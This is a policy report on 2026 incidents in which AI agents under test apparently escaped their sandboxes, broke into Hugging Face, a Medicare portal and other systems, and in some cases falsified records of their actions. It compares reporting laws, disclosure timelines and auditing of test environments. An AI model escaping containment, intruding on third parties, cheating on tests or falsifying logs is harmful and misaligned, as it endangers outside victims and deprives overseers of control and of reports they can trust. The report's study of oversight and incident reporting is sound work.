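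The claim is weaker for the general standards. Restricting shared credentials, managing configurations and stopping a run after a serious alert are sensible whichever direction an attack takes. A company that had applied ISO 27001 or the CSF thoroughly to its test environment would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. In a statement on the incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called established security fundamentals "essential" and said that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

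The older standards have a gap, which concerns who is harmed more than the direction of the attack. An organisation whose risk assessment centres on its own information can approve an open connection that endangers everyone else. UK AISI needed a rule that required it to consider harm to people outside the organisation.

Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that conventional monitoring may miss unauthorised actions by agents, and that isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Hugging Face's attackers moved between services in this way two months later.

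### Guidance still in preparation

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part would bring control incidents into NIST's core guidance, which a far wider group of organisations uses. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents among the agency's areas for future work.

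UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, four days before the US practices. The paper sets out the practices and controls that the institute considers most urgent, and argues that risks now arise during development itself. The institute hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal standards, and does not want to impose requirements on them. Auditors therefore cannot yet check anyone against the paper as a standard.

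By then the institute had finished the first phase of changes to its own tests, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluations. It had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The US agencies recommended very similar changes two weeks later, which suggests that the two governments' testers drew similar lessons from the summer.

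The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has guidance on the tests themselves. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* discusses how developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. The guidance describes emerging industry practice and is not binding on members. The Forum also has its own information-sharing arrangements, which were on the agenda in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A warning shared this way could have helped in 2026, when the same faulty scenario from Irregular affected several developers.

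## What must a developer report, to whom and how fast?

No law in force in July 2026 clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The US agencies' voluntary practices now cover such events, but the laws mostly cover deaths, injuries and very large losses. California and New York also require reports about some models that deceive their developers. The break-in may fall under those rules, depending on how regulators interpret a few words.

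### The state laws

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
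- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

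The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses that definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), and takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

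California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. A company in New York therefore can't extend the deadline by delaying its own determination. Both states also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. According to Infobae, New York's regulator says this warning does not replace the 72-hour report.

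The reports can be very short. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask for much more, including how the sandbox worked, what prompts the agents received, whether the developer had seen similar incidents before and how it plans to restart. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August report, but the reporting rule would not have required it to.

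Both states require all frontier developers to report but can fine only large ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

#### Risks from internal use

Large developers must also send each state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and due every three months by default. A developer can set another reasonable schedule itself in California, but needs the regulator's agreement in New York.

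Reports on risk assessments could alert a state to a dangerous test programme before anything goes wrong, since developers often test models long before release. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law requires these reports without setting minimum standards for the assessments, it rewards companies for assessing less. For example, a company that has never checked whether its test agents could reach the internet has no findings on this to report.

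#### Tests run by outsiders

The state reporting rules apply to developers, so Irregular and UK AISI have no duty under them as evaluators. A developer must still report a qualifying incident involving its model, even if someone else ran the test. California's reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident, which could be months later if the evaluator doesn't notice it. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August. A developer can reduce the risk of such delays by requiring its evaluators to report unexpected network activity immediately.

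### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

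The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for companies that sign it. They run from the time a developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights to the outside;
- **10 days** for a death;
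- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

A developer must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day category is much closer to the failures of 2026 than anything in the state laws, because it specifically mentions cyberattacks and does not require an injury. But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release on the EU market, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of cyber capability evaluations.

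### Cybersecurity, data-breach and securities rules

In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring critical-infrastructure organisations to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then moved its target date for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. No final rule appears to have been in force when the Hugging Face intrusion happened.

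The law requires the organisation whose systems suffer the incident to report it, and data-breach laws broadly do the same. If personal data leaks from a company's database, that company has to notify the authorities, even if the intruder was an AI agent that another organisation was testing. This works badly when the victim doesn't know about the break-in. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into didn't notice until Anthropic contacted them, so they could not have reported the break-ins before then.

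US securities rules require listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that would matter to investors. The rules cover threats to a company's own systems and information, so an attack by Google's model on a third party would not obviously count. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was publicly listed in July 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? | Maximum penalty |
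|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority such as the police | No; annual anonymised totals go to the Legislature and governor from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour warning, a suitable authority | No; annual anonymised totals go to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
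| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not automatically | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US critical-infrastructure law | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation | 72 hours once the final rule is in effect | CISA | No | No fixed fine; CISA can issue a subpoena and refer the case for court action |
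| EU data-protection law | Breach of personal data that is likely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data-protection authority, plus the people affected if the risk is high | Not automatically | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities rules | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides that it is material | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | Depends on the enforcement case |

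### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

#### The harm

Hugging Face lost control of servers, credentials and some private code, but nobody has reported an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion. That rules out the California and New York categories that depend on harm. Neither law requires the damaged property to belong to the developer, so losses at Hugging Face would count if they were large enough.

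OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model could take over several companies' networks without meeting that condition.

#### Deception

The remaining category doesn't require a victim, so the intrusion is most likely to qualify there, as deception against OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena considered the deception element uncertain because nobody had reported whether the agents hid what they were doing. METR has since found that some agents falsified records of their actions.

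This strengthens the case but doesn't settle it, because the deception has to be a means of subverting OpenAI's controls or monitoring. Most of the controls failed because agents exploited software flaws or used credentials, which doesn't necessarily involve deceiving anyone. The falsified entries look more like attempts to subvert monitoring, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed failed, and the law doesn't specify whether a failed attempt is enough.

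#### The test

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception against the developer, and only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI didn't design ExploitGym to test whether agents would falsify records or defeat the company's monitoring, so SB 53's exclusion probably doesn't apply. Arnold and Llerena also consider this element arguably met. The same reasoning applies to most cyber capability evaluations, including those at Irregular and UK AISI. Switching off a model's safeguards doesn't exempt a test from SB 53 either.

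OpenAI's decoy tests, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure, would probably be exempt from reporting to the extent that they were meant to elicit deceptive attacks on the company's controls. This exemption makes sense because a successful test of dishonesty could otherwise trigger a legal report. If an agent in such a test used deception to break into a real company, a regulator could argue that the exemption no longer applied, since the test was never meant to elicit that.

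#### The increased risk

The hardest condition to meet is that the event demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena argue that an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries is far less serious than the mass harm the law describes. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the routes to catastrophe the law lists.

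A regulator could reasonably decide this either way. The condition requires a developer to make the most difficult judgement before it files, when investigators know least. A cautious developer would have filed, since the form is short and confidential, but OpenAI can reasonably argue that it did not have to.

#### When the clock started

OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. Counting from that date, a report would have been due in California by 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July if it had been in force.

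The reporting period could start earlier, because deception against a developer doesn't require an outside victim. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. If they had also recognised this as deceptive subversion of the company's controls, California's deadline would have been 20 July and New York's 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. They probably didn't know enough to reach that conclusion.

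#### The European and federal rules

Under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from 20 July. A breach affecting an outside victim clearly qualifies. But the exclusion for testing before release may apply, because an unreleased research model ran most of the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest, and if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, the AI Office has a better argument that the duty to report applied. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion.

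If CISA's rule had been in effect, Hugging Face would have been the obvious organisation to report the attack, assuming the rule covered the company. OpenAI might also have had to report what agents did to its own research cluster on 19 July.

### Has any company filed?

No critical safety incident report about the intrusion has become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

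At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local also quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow's answer was reasonable given the facts then public, but 16 days later OpenAI and METR published the findings on falsified records, which would give the office good reason to reconsider.

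The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack. Cal OES's annual totals, due from January 2027, may give the first official indication of whether developers are filing anything.

OpenAI has since called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) calls the law a critical first step but says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

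State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report incidents such as a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls. It would not have required deception. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of very serious harm, so some of the same argument could still have arisen under SB 1047.

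New York is preparing to enforce its law. It opened a reporting and registration portal on 10 November, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later. The unit will use the same narrow definition as California.

### The near-miss gap

None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report what its staff learned from the port-sweep alert of 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face began. An outside expert who heard about the alert that week might have asked why the test was still running.

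NIST has moved towards covering such events. In May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed working definitions that treated attacks on AI and harm from AI differently. An attack counted as an incident if it "actually or imminently" put a system at risk, but a malfunction counted only if it caused harm. In October, the US agencies' voluntary practices removed that difference by covering near-misses and control incidents that caused no harm. State law still largely follows the older approach.

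#### How aviation collects near-misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but it had no established way to warn TWA's.

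The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. The FAA pays for the system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but doesn't see who sent each report.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may call the sender for details. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They then return the part of the form that identifies the sender, remove identifying details from the rest and add the account to a public database.

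The sender also gets legal protection, and so has a selfish reason to report quickly. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who filed within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the person has had no other violation in the past five years.

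The system has received around two million reports. They are useful for identifying hazards, but they are a poor measure of how common those hazards are because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

#### What AI could copy

The TWA crash closely resembles what happened in Irregular's tests, where each developer could see only its own results. A neutral body that received an early report from one developer could have warned the others.

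NIST's centre CAISI could play NASA's role, since it tests models and doesn't fine companies. But its invitation to report near-misses doesn't come with the legal protection that aviation reports have, and CAISI cannot promise that a state attorney general won't use the same facts in a lawsuit. Reports would also be harder to keep anonymous. Hundreds of thousands of people could file a report in aviation, but only a handful of companies run tests with thousands of frontier agents, so a description of the test environment might be enough to identify the company.

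Protecting individual employees might work better. SB 53 already bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or violations of the law itself. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But an engineer who reported an insecure package server could not be sure they would be protected from retaliation.

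Nuclear power relies on compulsory reports instead. US plants have long had to phone the regulator within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The eight-hour group includes conditions that could have stopped an important safety system from working, even if nobody needed the system at the time. The regulator normally publishes these notices, and an operator can withdraw one if further analysis shows the event was not reportable. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to report the failure of its network isolation on 27 June, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

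### The case against broader duties

A sensible reporting duty would cover only cases in which an agent reaches systems outside the test or takes over a control meant to contain it. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a single evaluation can involve tens of thousands of agents. If developers had to report every attempt, regulators would have trouble finding the serious cases. Developers could group events with the same cause, such as the several Irregular cases that came from one faulty scenario. They could describe less serious events in periodic summaries, which Arnold and Llerena also favour because summaries save time.

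Reports could also expose flaws that nobody has fixed. OpenAI's agents found zero-days in a product that many other companies use, and a government database of such details would attract hackers. This is a strong reason not to publish reports immediately, but a developer can still send a confidential first notice while the software's maker prepares a fix, because the current state forms don't require a technical description of the flaw. If regulators gain the right to ask for more detail, they will need somewhere secure to keep it.

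Short deadlines can produce bad information. Slides from a May workshop at NIST advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal duties. OpenAI took more than a month to publish a full account of the intrusion, but it publicly disclosed its role the day after making the connection, which suggests a brief notice within 72 hours is feasible. New York and California already let developers amend a report later.

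A more troubling objection is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its first break-ins by voluntarily searching its old runs. A company that fears fines or lawsuits might not search, and SB 53's 15-day reporting period never starts if nobody discovers the incident. Legal protection for companies that find and promptly report their own failures would help, if it excluded deliberate concealment. Requiring companies to review logs after every high-risk test would help more, because they could no longer avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

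The workshop slides also warn against treating a reporting duty as a substitute for the ability to respond. A report on 27 June could have protected Hugging Face only if its recipient had understood the danger and persuaded or ordered OpenAI to stop. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws require officials to review reports and allow them to pass the information on, but don't give them the power to halt a test.

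## How quickly and fully have testers disclosed incidents?

Few laws clearly applied to the 2026 incidents, so the organisations behind them mostly decided for themselves when to disclose them and how much to reveal. Anthropic and UK AISI published within about a week of discovering theirs. Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported it. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it made the connection, but waited four weeks to tell Australia that an agent had broken into a website of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

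### The dates compared

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to victims | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert about the test on 27 June; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | Contact confirmed, no date published | 21 July; full report on 26 August |
| OpenAI, Medicare | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The same email, since the victim was a government agency | 24 September, by the Australian government |
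| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one victim still not reached on 30 July | No date published | 30 July |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | GitHub before publication; no date for the others | UK AISI is itself a government body | 4 August |
| Meta | No date published | After a warning from Irregular | No date published | No date published | 5 August |
| Google | May | After a warning from Irregular | No date published | No date published | 18 September, after a press report |

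Nobody has published the dates on which Irregular warned Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, so the table below shows the longest time each company could have waited after the warning, counted from that day.

| Case | First harmful act to publication | Discovery to notice | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 10 days | Same day | 1 day; 37 days to the full report |
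| OpenAI, Medicare | 98 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic | At least 91 days | 3 days | 6 days |
| UK AISI | 10 days | Under 7 days for GitHub | 7 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 9 days |
| Google | At least 110 days | Unknown | Up to 53 days |

The fair starting date for measuring a disclosure delay depends on the purpose. If the purpose is to measure how long outsiders were exposed, the delay starts with the first harmful act, because a victim needs to change its passwords whether or not the tester has noticed. A tester's openness is better measured from the day it had good evidence that its agent had entered someone else's system.

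In the Hugging Face case that day was 20 July. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion, so OpenAI had no break-in at Hugging Face to disclose then. The 24 days between the alert and OpenAI's announcement show how slowly the company recognised a danger, which is a serious failing but not concealment. Counting only from discovery also makes a tester that rarely checks its logs look prompt, so a disclosure should give the dates of both the incident and its discovery.

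OpenAI's same-day notice to Hugging Face is weaker evidence of good practice than Anthropic's notice to victims, which took three days. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI needed its help to cancel stolen credentials. The victims Anthropic reached would not have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

### The Australian Medicare case

In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at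 around 4–5 am on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States. The agent retrieved public and non-public data and left a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public. It described the flaw, offered a briefing and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Dinheiro Vivo later reported that credentials were among the things the agent consulted, and nothing published so far explains the difference.

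Australian officials were also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

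Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He complained that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", but also said investigators would ask why government systems had missed the break-in (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

#### Was the agent in a test?

The agent was doing ordinary research with internet access inside OpenAI when the breach happened. OpenAI says this was during an evaluation of an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Dinheiro Vivo describes the setting more loosely as an internal environment for training and evaluation. Because the task was not a hacking test, a disclosure rule limited to cyber capability evaluations would not have covered the breach.

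#### The hearing and what followed

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said that the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but he now thought it "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

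Kwon gave another reason in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, saying that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This helps explain why they chose that inbox, but not why four weeks passed before anyone used it.

He told the inquiry that live monitoring had since allowed OpenAI to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, better monitoring could have shortened only the first part of the delay, the roughly 55 days before OpenAI found the break-in. The other 29 days passed after OpenAI knew, and it could have avoided them only by deciding to tell Australia sooner.

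The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up an Australian task force. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has not published the review's findings, so its account of the breach is also incomplete.

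OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In early December, the deadline for future reports was still undecided, and the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

### What the disclosures contained

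UK AISI published the most informative early account. A week after detecting its incident, it gave the number of runs for the two models involved, listed 19 unsanctioned actions in a technical report and admitted that its decisions on internet access and monitoring had contributed to it.

OpenAI's first notice was less detailed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the notice named the test and said the company had reduced the models' safeguards. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a promise of a technical report but no date for it. That report was the most detailed of any tester's, with a timeline accurate to the minute. It also contained the most embarrassing facts, including the decision to let the June run continue, which the public learned about two months after the event.

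Meta and Google have disclosed far less. Meta has mainly said what its case was not, and Google has defended its decision not to announce anything. Neither appears to have published a technical account or said how many runs it searched.

#### Numbers of runs searched

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and later about 481 million transcripts. UK AISI reviewed the 122 runs of its exercise and scanned about 40,000 older transcripts. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025 and, according to Information Age, covers "billions" of training and evaluation runs.

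These figures are hard to compare because a transcript can cover anything from a few minutes of work to several days, and each organisation searched for different things. Even a large search can miss a case, as Anthropic's first search did with the break-in of January 2026. Readers therefore need to know what each search looked for, which periods it left out and how the tester checked that it worked.

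#### Logs, names and outside reviewers

Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run in which Claude uploaded malware to PyPI. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims, whom it did not name. UK AISI named GitHub but not the project or the maintainer its agent had targeted. OpenAI named Hugging Face and Modal but referred to another company only as "Organization 1".

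The Hugging Face case is the easiest to check because the victim published its own records. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media, and released a detailed technical timeline a month before OpenAI released its own. Outsiders can compare the two accounts, but no such comparison is possible for any of the victims in Anthropic's incidents.

It is also the only case in which outside reviewers published their findings alongside the tester's full report. Anthropic and UK AISI announced plans for METR to review their incidents too, and Anthropic intended to give METR all its transcripts and some access to the models. Anthropic's terms were better than OpenAI's in one respect, because OpenAI's reviewers could not run the research model themselves.

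### Why testers have to look back

Victims do not reliably detect incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing, and neither had Services Australia. Hugging Face did detect its intruders, but it is a technology company that used AI to investigate, and the attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions. An agent that logs in once with a valid password is much harder to notice.

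Information Age reports that by October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. That is far more than the handful of cases that had become public by August, though the agents did not necessarily break into all of these organisations. Most of the incidents would probably not have been found without a search of old records.

Such searches are expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data. A small evaluator could not afford that, but it also has far fewer runs to check. The greater danger for an evaluator is that the records no longer exist, or that nobody can tell which runs used a faulty configuration. Delay can also destroy evidence held by the affected organisations, since many organisations delete their network logs after a few months.

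### Sharing among companies

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, runs a private channel where its members exchange warnings. According to slides from a NIST workshop in May, they share information about flaws in models (such as ways around their safeguards), attempts to steal or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

A test environment with an unnoticed live connection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, because the flaw is in the test, not the model. The Forum could easily add a category for containment failures. No public record shows whether its members exchanged warnings about the incidents of May to July.

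Public disclosure was effective. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic's search, which led Irregular to warn its other clients. Within eight days of its announcement, OpenAI had learned of another incident involving one of its models.

A private channel is still useful for details that would help attackers, such as an unpatched flaw, but a website owner who has never heard of the Forum won't be warned through it. Evaluators' other clients also need a warning. SC Media's commentary proposes a contract clause requiring an evaluator to notify every client whose runs used a faulty environment, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Under such a clause, Meta and Google would not have had to depend on Irregular's goodwill.

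### Reasons to wait

#### Unpatched flaws

Publishing a zero-day before a fix exists puts the software's users at risk. OpenAI therefore did not name the product when it said on 21 July that its agents had exploited third-party software. A week later, JFrog had confirmed that the product was its Artifactory software, and Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed to release notes listing eight vulnerabilities. A tester can therefore announce an incident promptly while withholding details that would help attackers.

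Patching does not justify waiting to tell the victim. The flaw in the Medicare portal stayed unpatched for at least 29 days after OpenAI documented it because nobody had told the agency that could fix it.

#### Mistakes in early accounts

In its first notice, Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data. It later added findings about customer content, then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role a third party played, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. These corrections seem to have done little harm, since the company had made clear in the first notice that its assessment was unfinished.

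Early explanations of why agents acted have held up less well than facts about what they accessed. Anthropic withdrew its early claims about what Claude had believed, and METR disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' main aim. An early notice should therefore describe what the agent accessed and leave the reasons for later.

#### Legal exposure

Companies have reason to fear that what they disclose will be used against them. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the week of OpenAI's full report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's outside counsel also took part in the investigation,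 and OpenAI says CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist them. Companies often use this arrangement to keep some findings confidential.

These fears are a better excuse for careful wording than for silence. OpenAI published damaging facts despite them, while Google stayed silent and a newspaper then ran a story. Australia plans to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, which would further weaken the excuse for silence.

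#### The victims' wishes

A victim may want time to repair its systems, or may not want to be named publicly. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. Officials in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

A short delay in publication to allow repairs is reasonable, and so is anonymity for a small company. But a victim's preference should not decide whether the incident becomes public, because other testers need to know about the failure. The people whose data an agent copied also have an interest in disclosure. Usually only the victim can identify and warn them, which is another reason to tell the victim immediately.

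### What a complete disclosure would contain

None of the testers published everything that outsiders needed. The best parts of their accounts suggest disclosure in two stages. The tester would tell victims on the day it finds good evidence of a break-in, through their security staff and a senior contact, and publish a short notice within about a week. A full account would follow within weeks and contain:

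- a timeline from the first warning sign to the last victim's notification, including alerts that staff dismissed, as in OpenAI's report;
- the network settings, the safeguards that were off and the instructions the agents received;
- the control that failed and the decision behind it, stated as plainly as UK AISI did;
- every unsanctioned action, with the number of runs for each model;
- the number of past runs searched, the period covered, the search method and any gaps in the records;
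- at least one redacted transcript, as Anthropic promised, and technical evidence for the victims' own investigators;
- the names of victims that agree to it, and a count and general description of the rest;
- an outside review that covers the safeguards as well as the agents' behaviour, with any limits on its scope;
- a dated list of corrections.

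## What can outside auditors check?

Outsiders have to take most of a tester's claims on trust, because the tester holds the settings and the logs. An external auditor can inspect a test environment before an incident or check the tester's claims after one. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028. Existing external reviews in the US are voluntary, and most examine models, monitoring systems or written risk reports rather than the test environment.

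Auditing a test environment is different from testing a model. An evaluator can show that a model can break into a hardened network without learning whether the sandbox would have contained the model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or access commitments.

### What an audit of a test environment would involve

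An auditor would probably start with the network rules, permissions and credentials that apply to each run. The auditor should read these from the running machines, because a written description can be wrong, as it was in Irregular's tests. This check proves what the settings allowed at one moment. At OpenAI, it would have revealed the shared credentials and the package server's internet connection, but not the zero-day that agents used to get through the server.

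To look for unknown flaws, the auditor has to attack the environment. An attack can prove that a way out exists, but not that none does, because a team with other tools or more time might find one. Two people working for a week are a poor substitute for tens of thousands of agents, so the auditor should also use agents, inside a second boundary in case they escape the first. The audit report should state which model the agents used and how long they ran.

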